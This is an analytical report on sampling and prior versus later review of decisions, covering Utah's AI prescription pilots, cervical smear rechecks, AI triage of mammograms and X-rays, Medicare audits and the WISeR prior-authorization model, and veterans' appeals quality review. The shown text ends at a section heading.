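Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in phase one and that the office had begun an independent review of the data. The review partly answers Mello and the College of Physicians, but its value will depend on whether outside doctors re-examine the cases or only check the company's totals. Doctronic had told the Associated Press in July that it expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Its first 12 months end in late October, and the office must decide whether to extend them. Legion and a third renewal company,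 August AI, follow the same sequence of prior and later review, but the FAQ does not list either company's current phase.

Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reported on 9 October that Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on to the experiment, and listed Nolla Health among the pilots. Unlike Doctronic's AI, Nolla's is allowed to diagnose a patient and start a new prescription. The state limits it to creams and gels for mild acne in adults, and excludes pregnant patients.

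Nolla's review rules are stricter than Doctronic's in several respects. In the first stage, two independent doctors must approve each prescription. To advance to later review, done weekly, the company needs at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" (cases the AI must refuse or escalate) across hundreds of cases. Only patients who should trigger a hard stop can test the second condition. If 30 of 300 patients should trigger one and the AI stops all 30, it could still be missing as many as one in ten such cases. In the final stage, doctors review at least 10% of cases each month, plus every case with a reported adverse event or disagreement.

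Nolla must also report any severe adverse event or critical failure to the state within 24 hours, and doctors then immediately resume reviewing every case. Doctronic's review schedule has no automatic return to full review. Doctronic must report harm it learns of, and the state can end the agreement at any time, but the AI continues to send renewals to pharmacies while the state decides whether to do so.

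## Rechecking of negative cervical smears

In the later phases of the Utah pilot, doctors review renewals that have already gone out. American laboratories, by contrast, must recheck at least 10% of the cervical smears their staff have read as negative, and must do so before reporting results for that sample. The other negative results go out after a single reading, and a mistake among them can stay hidden for years. Most of the readers are human, but machines have sorted these slides since the 1990s, and researchers now propose that AI clear mammograms and chest X-rays in much the same way.

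### What a missed lesion means

A cervical smear is a sample of cells from the neck of the womb. A cytotechnologist, a technician trained to read these samples, checks the slide under a microscope for abnormal cells that could become cancer. A woman with such cells usually feels well, so she has no reason to question a negative result, and her next smear may be three to five years away.

That delay can be fatal. The *National Coverage Analysis (NCA) Proposed Decision Memo* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, gives older American five-year survival rates of 90.9% for women whose cancer had not spread beyond the cervix and 16.1% for women whose cancer had reached distant organs.

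According to *Alternative technologies in cervical cancer screening*, which describes a randomised trial, a single smear misses between 30% and 70% of all cervical intraepithelial neoplasia (CIN), the abnormal growth that can precede cancer. Some of these lesions disappear without treatment, but a smear detects about 80–90% of the lesions that would become invasive within a few years. False negatives are still a small share of all negative results because few of the women screened have a lesion.

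### The 10% rule

The federal rule is section 493.1274 of title 42, reproduced in *Analytic Systems* on eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. If the cytotechnologist sees anything abnormal, or even cells that are merely reacting to irritation, a senior specialist called the technical supervisor must confirm the finding. If the cytotechnologist sees nothing wrong, the laboratory needs to have only 10% of those cases reread, by a supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist.

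The laboratory must select these cases at random from its whole caseload and include some from women with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. It may not report a selected case until the second reading is complete. Wadsworth Center (2016), New York State's public health laboratory, sets the same condition in its own standard. The recheck is therefore prior review of a sample. Any error the second reader recognises does no harm, and only a tenth of the negative results have to wait.

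Including high-risk women helps the recheck find more errors but makes the overall error rate harder to estimate. A laboratory that samples these women more heavily must weight its results by risk group, as with any stratified sample. The federal rule requires a yearly count of negatives that a second reading changed to abnormal, but it doesn't require a breakdown by risk group, so the raw figure may overstate the error rate.

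The technical supervisor also uses the 10% review to help set a workload limit for each cytotechnologist, and reassesses that limit at least every six months. Nobody may read more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and reading 100 must take at least eight hours, an average of 4.8 minutes per slide.

### How many errors the recheck reaches

Suppose that 1% of the women screened have a lesion (a figure assumed for this example) and that the first reader misses half of these lesions, the middle of the published range. About 50 of every 10,000 negative smears would then be from women with missed lesions. A random 10% recheck would cover 1,000 of the 10,000 smears, including about five of the 50.

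The number of those five that the second reader recognises depends on why the first reader missed them. If the first reader was tired or hurried, a careful colleague might catch four. But the swab may have picked up no abnormal cells, and then no reader could find any on the slide. *Poor Cervical Cancer Screening Attendance and False Negatives*, a study from Asturias in Spain, describes a blind review of earlier negative smears in which the reviewers classed only 27.1% as false negatives. In other studies, the share ranged from 15% to 65%. At 27%, the second reader would recognise one or two of the five.

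So the recheck corrects between one and four of the 50 errors, and at least 46 women still get a wrong result. If ten of the women had a lesion that would soon become invasive, the first reader would miss one or two of these lesions, and each missed smear would have the same one in ten chance of a second reading.

The recheck is also a weak test of individual readers. Suppose a cytotechnologist reads 6,000 negative smears in six months and the laboratory rechecks 600, which contain about three missed lesions. A second reader who recognises half of those lesions will find 1.5 on average. If a colleague misses twice as many lesions, the second reader will find three on average, but about one time in five will find one or none. A supervisor who uses these results to set workload limits will therefore often mistake luck for skill. Several years of results would distinguish the two cytotechnologists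 better, as long as neither one's accuracy changed much over that time.

### The five-year look-back

When a woman turns out to have a high-grade lesion or cancer, the laboratory must also review all of her negative smears from the previous five years that it still has. If it finds a significant discrepancy that affects her current care, it must tell her doctor and issue an amended report.

This look-back concerns one patient, whereas those in the first section reopened all decisions of the same kind. If the old slide shows that a cytotechnologist overlooked a particular type of cell, the rule doesn't require the laboratory to reread other slides that cytotechnologist examined, only to compare each reader's results with its overall figures, record the reasons for any deviation and take corrective action where appropriate. A conscientious laboratory could reread more slides as part of that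 duty. The look-back usually comes too late for the patient, since her doctor already knows about the lesion.

Rechecking earlier negative smears from women later diagnosed with cancer is mainly useful as a source of known errors, but reviewers who know that a woman has cancer may see warning signs in cells that they would otherwise pass. Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023), in *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, describe how the Polish screening programme dealt with this. The researchers matched the screening database against the national cancer registry and collected negative slides from up to 42 months before a cancer diagnosis. For each slide, they added two others to blind the reviewers. Three pathologists, each with 30 years' experience, reread the whole set independently, and at least two had to agree on a result. Matching against a registry also finds women whose cancer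 another laboratory diagnosed.

### A quick look at every slide

*Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, dates the first proposal for rapid rescreening to 1995. A second reader spends 60 seconds on every slide that was negative or too poor to interpret, instead of rereading a tenth of the negative slides at normal speed. By 1999 every laboratory in Wales and 96% of those in England used some form of this method.

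According to the review, the quick look had proved as sensitive as the 10% recheck in preventing false negatives. The 10% recheck is easy to match. In the example above, a second reader who recognised 80% of the lesions in the 10% sample would find four of the 50 missed lesions. A rapid reader who looked at every slide would find as many by recognising only 8% of them, and would find 15 by recognising 30%.

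Rapid rescreening takes more time in total. Spending 60 seconds on each of 10,000 slides takes 167 hours, while fully reading 1,000 slides at the fastest pace the American rule allows takes 80. But rapid rescreening finds more missed lesions per hour than full reading if readers recognise more than about 17% of the missed lesions. Each laboratory can test whether its readers do, as at least two Welsh laboratories did by slipping known positive slides into the pile.

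Some laboratories do the quick review before the full reading. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* describes a 16-month programme at McGill University Health Center in Montreal that covered 51,792 routine smears. Up to 15 cytotechnologists spent 15 to 30 minutes a day quickly reviewing sets of about 20 slides, or 45–90 seconds a slide. The laboratory used the results to estimate how sensitive its readers were, individually and together. If the quick review finds 40 true lesions and the full readings find 32 of them, the estimated sensitivity is 80%. This method uses every slide instead of a tenth of them, so it gives much more information about each reader. The estimate is probably too high, though, because lesions with a few small abnormal cells are hard to see at either speed, and the calculation leaves out any lesion that both readings miss.

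McGill left its high-risk patients out of this programme. A pathologist reviewed all their smears, including those that the cytotechnologist had read as negative. American practice is moving in a similar direction. Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes almost all cervical cancer, and many women now have an HPV test before or alongside a smear. According to CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, under an accreditation checklist the 10% recheck should now include negative smears from women who tested positive for HPV, and some laboratories recheck all of these.

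Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 negative smears come from HPV-positive women and contain 30 of the 50 missed lesions (the 500 and the 30 are invented). Rereading all 500 would take half the work of the random recheck and cover six times as many missed lesions. The laboratory would still need to reread a small random sample of the other 9,500 to estimate how many missed lesions they contain.

### Machines that choose the slides

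The first commercial devices were also designed for the second reading. *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* describes PAPNET, a system for rescreening smears that a person had already read. Laboratories shipped their slides to a central site, where a neural network picked out the fields most worth reviewing. The images came back on tape or disc for a person to examine on a monitor.

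Accounts of PAPNET's success differ. The same article says PAPNET and its rival, the AutoPap 300 QC, could find far more false negatives. *Validation of AI-assisted ThinPrep® Pap test screening*, a 2024 study of a newer system, says PAPNET raised sensitivity only slightly and was expensive for a device that could only recheck negatives. PAPNET has since left the American market.

AutoPap, later renamed FocalPoint, became a primary screener, so it could now clear a slide as negative before any person had read it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, approved this use for conventional smears in 1998 and for SurePath, a method that first suspends the cells in liquid, in 2001. *Primary screening for cervical cancer precursors* explains how AutoPap sorts slides. The device measures many features of the cells and combines them into a score. Slides with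 a low probability of abnormality go into a "no further review" category. The rest go to a human reader, sorted into five ranks by how suspicious the device rated them.

Trials of automated screening have produced conflicting results. *Alternative technologies* reports that in an early randomised study, automation-assisted screening found almost twice as many invasive cancers and high-grade lesions as conventional reading. A later study found about the same number with either method. Whether it is safe to leave slides unread depends on how many lesions are among the slides the machine sets aside, which detection rates alone don't measure.

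The 10% rule doesn't clearly cover slides that the machine cleared. It applies to smears that a cytotechnologist or cytology supervisor has interpreted as negative, and nobody has interpreted these. Under a separate paragraph, laboratories using automated devices must follow the manufacturer's instructions and the other applicable requirements. Read literally, the rule leaves the design of any sampling check on cleared slides largely to the manufacturer and the FDA, which is odd because a machine's errors cluster easily.

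### AI that clears mammograms and X-rays

Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, simulated the same arrangement for breast screening. They ran Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer within a year, on 114,229 mammograms from one American institution. Radiologists had already read all of them, and 864 of the women had a cancer diagnosis within 12 months. The researchers could therefore work out what would have happened if the AI had cleared every mammogram below a given score. The table shows the results for three of their thresholds.

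| Risk score at or below which AI clears | Mammograms cleared | Cancers among them | Of these, cancers radiologists had caught | Healthy women spared a recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 11,287 (10%) | 3 | 2 | 593 |
| 0.05 | 41,127 (36%) | 49 | 30 | 2,444 |
| 0.20 | 85,220 (75%) | 223 | 141 | 5,803 |

At a threshold of 0.05, the AI would have removed over a third of the work and missed 30 cancers that the radiologists caught. Bernstein and colleagues nevertheless estimate no additional missed cancers at this threshold, because they assume that radiologists with fewer images to read would find 30% of the 129 cancers they otherwise miss among the remaining mammograms. That is about 39 cancers, which more than offsets the 30. They say that the true rate is unknown and that 30% is only an illustration. Without this assumed gain, 30 more cancers would be missed.

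The number of cancers among the cleared mammograms depends heavily on the choice of model. When Mirai clears about 70% of mammograms, the cleared ones contain 17% of the cancers that radiologists caught at screening. In Norway, *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* found only 1.8% of such cancers among the 70% with the lowest scores from a commercial system. The women and the screening programmes differ, but hardly enough to explain a roughly tenfold gap.

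Once an AI clears images on its own, the fourth column of the table can no longer be filled in, because no radiologist has read them. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* for British hospitals, which normally monitor quality by comparing radiologists' reports. They suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI called normal, because harm is reported to regulators too rarely for hospitals to rely on those reports alone. The question is hypothetical in the UK for now, because the law requires a human to sign off each report.

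Such a sample needs to be large. If radiologists reread 10% of the mammograms that Mirai cleared at the 0.05 threshold, they would read about 4,100, catch three cancers, and recall about 240 healthy women.

Even a large sample can mislead an auditor who looks only at the error rate among cleared images. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 studies of AI that sorts chest X-rays. Among the X-rays that the AI cleared, about 0.10% were abnormal in an Indian study and 0.08% in a study from visa centres in the United Arab Emirates. An audit of cleared images would therefore make the two systems look about equally good, but the Indian system missed a third of all abnormal X-rays and the Emirati one missed 4%. Abnormalities were much rarer in the Indian data, so even a poor detector left few among a million cleared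 images. An auditor needs to know how many abnormalities the system found as well as how many it missed.

The same review includes a Moscow study by several of its authors, in which the AI sorted 54.8% of 575,549 X-rays from routine check-ups as normal. Vasilev reports clinically significant discrepancies in 0.05% of cases. That figure is 290 missed abnormalities as a share of all the X-rays, and the rate among those the AI cleared is 0.09%. The review also reports perfect specificity, meaning the system never flagged a healthy person. It appears to reach this by counting as abnormal every X-ray that the AI did not clear. That would mean 45% of people at a routine check-up had abnormal X-rays, although the review gives the usual range as 1–20%.

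### Cancers found between screenings

Some screening errors become apparent without an audit. A woman whose mammogram was negative may find a cancerous lump before her next appointment. Doctors call this an interval cancer, and screening programmes count these cancers as a delayed check on their readers. The check can reveal cancers that every reviewer would have missed, because it doesn't depend on someone rereading the mammogram.

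But an interval cancer doesn't show that the first reader made a mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 cases (31%) and none in the other 82, because the tumour was invisible or had not yet formed. A count of interval cancers also leaves out slow-growing cancers that a reader missed but that caused no symptoms before the next screening.

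Because interval cancers are rare, comparing two ways of screening takes many women and a long time. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading. According to HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026), there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 cancers against 93. The trial enrolled its last women in December 2022 and followed participants for two years, and the results appeared in January 2026. The results support using AI as an aid but not letting it clear images without a radiologist, because one radiologist still read every low-risk mammogram, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*.

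A hospital that tracks interval cancers and updates its AI every year would therefore learn mainly about versions it no longer uses. Rereading a random sample of cleared images gives results within weeks, but only for cancers that a radiologist can see. In the Mirai simulation at the 0.05 threshold, a radiologist could see 30 of the 49 cancers.

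## Medicare payments and the deterrent effect of audits

Auditing payments can change the claims themselves, because people who know they may be checked have a reason to stop billing for things they shouldn't. Rechecking smears, by contrast, doesn't change how many women have lesions. Some of the best evidence on the deterrent effect of audits comes from Medicare, the US public health insurance for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. Its software pays most claims before anyone looks at the medical record, and auditors review a few of them later.

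### How a claim becomes a payment

Under traditional Medicare, a hospital or doctor treats the patient and then files a claim listing codes for the diagnosis and treatment. According to MedPAC's *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), a chapter by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, private contractors process these claims for CMS, which runs the programme. In the 2023 financial year they handled about 1.14 billion claims and paid out $431.5 billion, roughly $380 a claim.

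The contractors' software first checks that the claim is complete and the patient is enrolled. It then looks for duplicates, which takes care because two identical operations on one day may be a double bill or surgery on both the left and right sides. Finally, it applies Medicare's coverage and billing rules. More than 4.5 million of these rules concern codes that don't belong together or quantities that make no sense, such as trimming 13 toenails. If the claim passes, the contractor must pay it within 30 days or owe the provider interest.

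Software reviews every claim before payment, but it checks only what the provider entered. It will reject a claim for trimming 13 toenails, but when a claim lists ten, it can't determine whether the patient needed the treatment or was even present. That evidence is in the provider's records, which nobody at Medicare reads for most claims.

### The random sample

CMS estimates how many payments are wrong by auditing a random sample of claims each year. CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* describes a stratified sample, which reviewers check against Medicare's coverage, coding and payment rules. The sample contains about 37,500 claims, or one in 30,000. According to AAPC, an association of medical coders, CMS cut it from 50,000 starting with reporting year 2025. The cut by itself widens the margin of error by about 15%. With a simple random sample of 37,500, CMS could still estimate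 an error rate near 7% to within about 0.3 percentage points. The real margin is different because CMS samples by stratum and counts dollars rather than claims, so a few expensive claims can change the total.

The latest improper payment rate for fee-for-service Medicare is 7.32%, or $33.96 billion, up from 6.55% and $28.83 billion a year earlier, according to Hospice News' *Improper Fee-For-Service Medicare Payments Rise to $33B* (2026). The claims date from July 2024 to June 2025, so the oldest were more than two years old when the figure appeared in November 2026.

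These billions include more than stolen money. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) defines an improper payment as one that doesn't meet the programme's payment requirements. The definition covers underpayments and payments with too little paperwork for the reviewer to decide whether they were proper. Payments with too little paperwork make up most of the total. The total can therefore include a payment to a hospital that gave a necessary treatment but lost the doctor's notes, as well as a payment to a company that billed for a patient it never saw.

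The rate can also miss fraud. CMS counts every fraudulent payment as improper, but a reviewer may approve one if the forged record is complete and convincing. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Recommends Changes to CMS Medicare Fraud Risk Process* (2026) summarises a November report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO found that CMS ranks the weaknesses in its programme partly by how likely they are to cause improper payments, but doesn't separately estimate the likelihood of fraud. When the auditors asked for Medicare's fraud risk profile, the officials responsible didn't recognise the term.

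### Audits that reclaim money

The contractors correct the wrong claims found in the random sample, but this recovers very little money. If sampled claims were of average size, the whole sample would be worth about $14 million and would include about $1 million in improper payments, compared with $34 billion in improper payments nationally.

Medicare relies on targeted audits to get money back. Companies called recovery audit contractors look for types of claims that are often wrong, request the records and reclaim payments that break the rules. Other contractors investigate suspicious providers and refer cases to law enforcement. Targeted audits like these can't measure the overall error rate.

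How Medicare pays its auditors affects what they find. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, recalls that earlier contingency-fee audits led to so many denials that a large backlog of appeals built up. Under a contingency fee, auditors keep a share of the money they reclaim, so they have good reason to call a borderline payment improper.

### When a false claim is worth making

The usual economic model of deterrence fits in one line. Someone who files a false claim gains G if nobody notices. With probability q somebody does, and the claimant then loses F, which includes the repayment and any further penalty. A claimant who cares only about the average result will file the claim when

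G > qF

Suppose a clinic bills $1,000 for a treatment that never took place, so the whole payment is profit. If the clinic only has to return the money when caught, F equals G, and the claim is profitable on average at any chance of detection below 100%. The table shows how much the clinic can expect to keep and how large the total penalty would have to be to make the claim unprofitable.

| Chance of detection | Average profit if the clinic only repays | Total penalty at which the claim stops paying |
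|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500 | $2,000 |
| 20% | $800 | $5,000 |
| 4% | $960 | $25,000 |
| 1% | $990 | $100,000 |

The 4% row matches the sampling example in the first section. In practice q is unknown, because nobody has a list of the false claims that went through. *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Explainable Health Care Fraud Detection* (2022) likewise notes that the hospitals the Justice Department has pursued are probably only some of the fraudulent ones.

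Auditors can raise F by extrapolating. If 10% of a random sample of a provider's claims are false, they demand back 10% of everything the provider received, so false claims outside the sample no longer bring any profit. CMS wants to do more of this with Medicare Advantage, the private plans that it pays a monthly sum per patient. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Seeks to “CRUSH” Fraud, Waste, and Abuse in Federal Health Programs* (2026) describes a rule proposed in November that would let CMS extrapolate from audits of payments as far back as 2018. But extrapolation only recovers the gain. If auditors reach one provider in ten, cheating is still profitable on average unless those caught also face a fine, a prison sentence or exclusion from Medicare.

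Requiring repayment deters unnecessary care more than it deters billing for care that was never given. Medicare pays hospitals a fixed amount per stay for each broad type of diagnosis, and the hospital keeps whatever it doesn't spend on the patient. If Medicare pays $6,000 for an unnecessary stay that costs the hospital $4,500, the hospital gains $1,500. If an auditor reclaims the payment, the hospital loses the $4,500 it spent. A 25% chance of detection is then enough to remove the expected profit, even without a fine.

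The formula assumes an actor who knows that audits happen, cares about the penalty and can act differently. Each assumption can fail. A clerk who misunderstands a billing code doesn't know that the claims are wrong, so the threat of an audit helps only if it prompts the hospital to train its staff. An owner who plans to close the company before the auditors arrive has little to fear from them. Audits can deter the people who submit claims but not Medicare's payment software, which will pay the same false claim again until someone rewrites the rule that allowed it.

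Researchers who simulate audits have to make these assumptions. *Combatting Fraud in Artificial Currency Based Government Benefits Programs* (2024) applies an audit scheme to transit passes for federal employees in Washington, where an earlier investigation had found that about a quarter of the money claimed in 2006, at least $17 million, was potentially fraudulent. In the simulation, the audits save far more than they cost, and they could become more expensive than the fraud only if each audit cost more than about $125. But the simulated commuters respond to incentives because the model is built that way, so testing whether real providers respond too requires data on real audits.

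### What hospitals did when auditors came more often

In *Monitoring for Waste* (2023), Maggie Shi, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied Medicare's largest monitoring programme, in which auditors looked for unnecessary hospital admissions and reclaimed the payments for them.

Auditors go where they expect to find errors, so heavily audited hospitals would probably have more unnecessary admissions than the rest, and a simple comparison might make the audits appear to cause them. Shi therefore used differences in audit intensity that were plausibly unrelated to a hospital's own conduct. If two similar hospitals face different chances of an audit for reasons outside their control, and admissions then fall at the one with the higher chance, the audits are the likely cause.

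She also compared patients whose admissions were more or less likely to attract an audit. This comparison helps rule out hospital-wide explanations, such as new management, and lets her check what happens to the patients whom hospitals stop admitting. Both comparisons assume that the differences in audit intensity are effectively random, which the data can support but not prove.

Medicare saved $24–29 for every dollar it spent on monitoring. Most of the savings came from admissions that hospitals stopped making, and the rest from payments that auditors reclaimed for past ones. Counting only the reclaimed payments would therefore miss more than half of the programme's benefit.

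The break-even rule in the first section leaves out deterrence. If audits that correct 4% of errors also lead claimants to file 10% fewer false claims, they prevent more than twice as many errors as they correct. The rule therefore understates the value of later review when errors come from people who respond to audits, though not when they come from the software.

The hospitals bore costs that don't appear in Medicare's budget. Shi's earlier draft, *The Costs and Benefits of Monitoring Providers* (2021), put them at $173 for every $1,000 that Medicare saved, but the abstract of the final version no longer gives this figure. If it were still about right, hospitals would have spent $4–5 for each dollar that Medicare spent on monitoring, and the total cost would be five or six times what the government paid. That would still be well below the $24–29 that Medicare saved per dollar of monitoring,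 although part of that saving is money that hospitals no longer receive.

Most of these costs came at the start, and they included technology for assessing whether a patient needed to be admitted. Although the audits took place after payment, they led hospitals to do more checking before admission, at their own expense and with the patient and the records in front of them.

Shi found no evidence that the audits harmed the health of marginal patients, those whom a hospital would have admitted under light auditing but turned away under heavy auditing. This suggests that hospitals mostly cut care of little value. But the finding is an average, and a few of these patients could have been harmed without changing it.

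### Ambulance rides to dialysis

Shi measured the effects of audits but did not test whether checking before payment would have achieved more. *Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches for ambulance rides to dialysis, where fraud was common. Patients with failing kidneys travel to dialysis on a regular schedule. Medicare pays for an ambulance only if the patient is too ill to travel safely any other way, but it pays generously, and some companies billed for patients who could have taken a taxi. Between 2003 and 2017, Medicare spent $7.7 billion on 37.5 million ambulance rides to dialysis, about $205 each.

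The government tried two remedies. Prosecutors brought criminal and civil cases against companies after the fact, and CMS introduced prior authorization, under which it agrees in advance that a patient qualifies. Each remedy began at different times in different parts of the country, so the researchers could compare places where it had begun with places where it hadn't.

Prior authorization cut rides by 68%, according to an account of the study from the University of Utah, where Eliason works. Criminal cases cut rides by 24% and billing by 19%. The researchers detected no effect from civil cases when they compared ambulance companies in districts with active civil litigation to those elsewhere.

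The deterrence formula suggests why. A company with no approval doesn't get paid, so G is zero and nobody has to catch or convict anyone. Prosecution doesn't change G and relies on q, which is small when each case takes investigators a lot of work. A criminal conviction at least makes F very large, but a civil suit mostly costs money, which an owner may see as a cost of doing business.

This result is consistent with Shi's. Eliason and colleagues compared prior review with lawsuits, which reach few companies, whereas Shi studied routine audits. Hospitals also differ from ambulance companies, many of which disappeared once prior authorization began. A hospital expects to bill Medicare for decades and has staff who can change how it admits patients. So the ambulance study is good evidence that occasional prosecution is a weak substitute for prior review, but it leaves open how well frequent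 audits would have worked.

Dialysis rides are also unusually well suited to prior review. If all the rides that disappeared were unnecessary, the error rate was about 68%. With a loss of $205 per wrong ride and the other values from the first section's example, prior review is worthwhile if it costs less than about $110 per ride. One decision about a patient can cover many trips, which lowers the cost per ride.

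For Medicare claims as a whole, even if every improper dollar were a real loss, reviewing every claim in advance would save money only if each review cost less than about $21. If three quarters of the improper total were paperwork failures for care that patients needed (an invented fraction), the limit would fall to about $4.50, far too little to pay a nurse to read a hospital record. This is a reason for Medicare to reserve prior authorization for services with a high rate of unnecessary use, and according to MedPAC, it roughly does so. Those services include some cosmetic procedures and spinal surgeries, as well as non-emergency ambulance transport.

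### What patients pay for prior authorization

These limits all include little for delay. The example allows $1 a case, which may be right when a claim form is held up but not when a person in pain is waiting for care. Eliason and his co-authors worried that patients who lost their ambulance rides would skip dialysis, which can be fatal. They found that patients' health outcomes did not change after prior authorization began, and concluded that most of the rides had been medically unnecessary.

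That reassurance applies to transport that most patients could replace with a car. It applies less to an operation, which patients would have to pay for themselves if they got it elsewhere. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), which CMS launched on 1 January 2026, tests prior authorization on a wider range of care. Technology companies use AI to review requests for selected services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The model is due to run for six years. CMS has postponed two of the planned services. According to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, those two account for under 1% of traditional Medicare's spending on all the planned services.

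Ensemble Health Partners, which sells billing services to hospitals, says on its page *The WISeR Model* that a provider can request approval in advance or treat the patient first and go through a review before payment. Treating first avoids the wait, but the provider risks not being paid for work already done. Ensemble also says that a licensed clinician must review any refusal before it is issued. As described, this safeguard does not necessarily cover the cases the software would approve, where a mistake costs Medicare money and rarely hurts the patient.

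National Law Review's *New WISeR Model Aims to Leverage AI Technology to Reduce Costs* (2025) explains that the reviewing companies receive a percentage of the savings from the care they prevent. DLA Piper compares this with the old contingency-fee audits and warns of another backlog of appeals. The incentive may do more damage under WISeR, because a wrongful refusal before treatment can leave the patient untreated, whereas a hospital can win back money wrongly recovered from it afterwards.

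Appeals are also a poor measure of the harm. DLA Piper notes that a provider can appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim. If the provider won't take that financial risk, or the patient gives up waiting, there is no claim and no appeal. Medicare's accounts then show a saving, but not whether the patient needed the care. Similarly, a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

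Evidence from WISeR's first year is mostly about delay, which the two sides measure differently. In a June letter published by the Office of Representative DelBene (2026), members of Congress quote a reported turnaround of one to about three days. They object that this seems to cover only the company's decision time, not the full wait until the doctor receives the tracking number needed to submit a claim. They asked CMS for averages, medians and the full distribution of waiting times in each state. The distribution matters because the average can be two days even when some patients wait for weeks.

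*New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Cantwell's office, reports longer waits at 16 hospitals in Washington State, based on data from the state's hospital association. EFF, a digital rights group, sued for CMS's records on the model and released about 1,000 pages, including contracts, status reports and complaints from providers. EFF says the records show widespread delays and denials and include reports of harm to patients.

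Both accounts come from opponents of the model, and complaints overrepresent the cases that went badly. The accounts establish that some patients waited and some providers reported harm, but not how often this happened or how much of the refused care was useless. Because WISeR covers only six states, researchers could compare patients there with similar patients elsewhere, as the ambulance study did, and look at hospital admissions and deaths as well as spending.

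The model may not last long enough for a full comparison. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in December 2025 would ban it and any later test of prior authorization in traditional Medicare by the same CMS innovation centre. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* describes a second way it could end. CMS as a whole, however, is moving toward stopping improper payments before they go out instead of recovering them later. It proposed a rule with that aim in November and expects the rule to save nearly $90 billion over ten years.

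## Veterans' appeals and tax returns: what reviewers learn from a sample

Medicare's audits changed what hospitals did because hospitals stood to lose money. Reviewers can also improve decisions by finding out what goes wrong and telling the people who make the decisions or the developers of a model. Two American agencies have long drawn random samples partly for this purpose. At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, the reviewers had no measurable effect even on the cases they reviewed. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has found its sample more useful because it helps the agency choose which tax returns to audit next.

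### The experiment at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

A veteran who disagrees with the government's decision on a disability claim can appeal to the Board, where a judge reads the file, often thousands of pages long, and writes a new decision. A veteran who loses there can go on to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. The court usually remands the case, which means the Board has to decide it again. It seldom overturns a decision outright.

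The Board randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for quality review by a team of full-time attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the draft before the veteran received it. Like the 10% recheck of cervical smears, this review covered only a sample but took place before the decisions took effect.

Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, treated the programme as an experiment. The attorneys read a random selection of drafts, so the reviewed and unreviewed drafts should have contained about the same share of errors before review. If the memos worked, veterans should have appealed fewer of the reviewed decisions and the court should have sent fewer of them back. The researchers compared the two groups in nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016 and found no appreciable difference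 in how often veterans appealed or the court sent decisions back. Their estimates were precise, so a small sample doesn't explain the result.

The comparison can't detect every benefit. If a judge learned something from a memo, all of that judge's later decisions would improve, whether or not the attorneys reviewed them, and the difference between the two groups would stay at zero. So the experiment is strong evidence that review did not improve the reviewed decisions, but weaker evidence about whether judges learned from it.

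Later figures give little sign of such learning, though. Curda (2023) testified to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *VA Disability Benefits*, that the court wholly or partly remanded over 80% of the cases appealed to it in fiscal years 2019–2022.

### How 94% accuracy can coexist with 80% remands

The Board reported an accuracy rate of 94% for 2018, and its figure had been between 91% and 95% for over a decade. These figures can be reconciled with the court's record because few veterans appeal. In its comments on Curda's testimony, the Board says that over 92% of its decisions never go to the court. If veterans appeal 8% of decisions and the court sends back 80% of those, only 6.4% of all decisions come back.

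But if the Board's reported 94% accuracy were right, those 6.4% would already account for all its errors. That would leave none among the decisions nobody appealed, which is hard to believe, since many people with a good case never appeal.

Appealed cases are an unrepresentative sample, so comparing the reviewers and the court on the same decisions is more informative. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an opinion piece by two of the researchers, reports that the Board's attorneys flagged defective reasoning at one sixth of the court's rate. Veterans appealed decisions the attorneys had passed as error-free about as often as unreviewed decisions, and the court reversed or remanded three quarters of those appeals. The Board could therefore learn almost nothing from a clean review about how a decision would fare in court.

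The Board disputes that a remand is a sign of bad work. Most remands result from an agreement between the parties, not a judge's ruling, and they typically concern whether the Board explained its reasoning well enough. The court reverses only one or two dozen decisions a year out of 7,000–9,000 appeals. Many of the remanded decisions may therefore have reached the right result. But court officials told GAO that the agreements to remand generally acknowledge a legal or factual error or a need for more information. Either way, the veteran has to wait for another decision, and in 2022 cases remanded by the court made up almost 14% of the Board's workload.

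### Why the reviewers found so little

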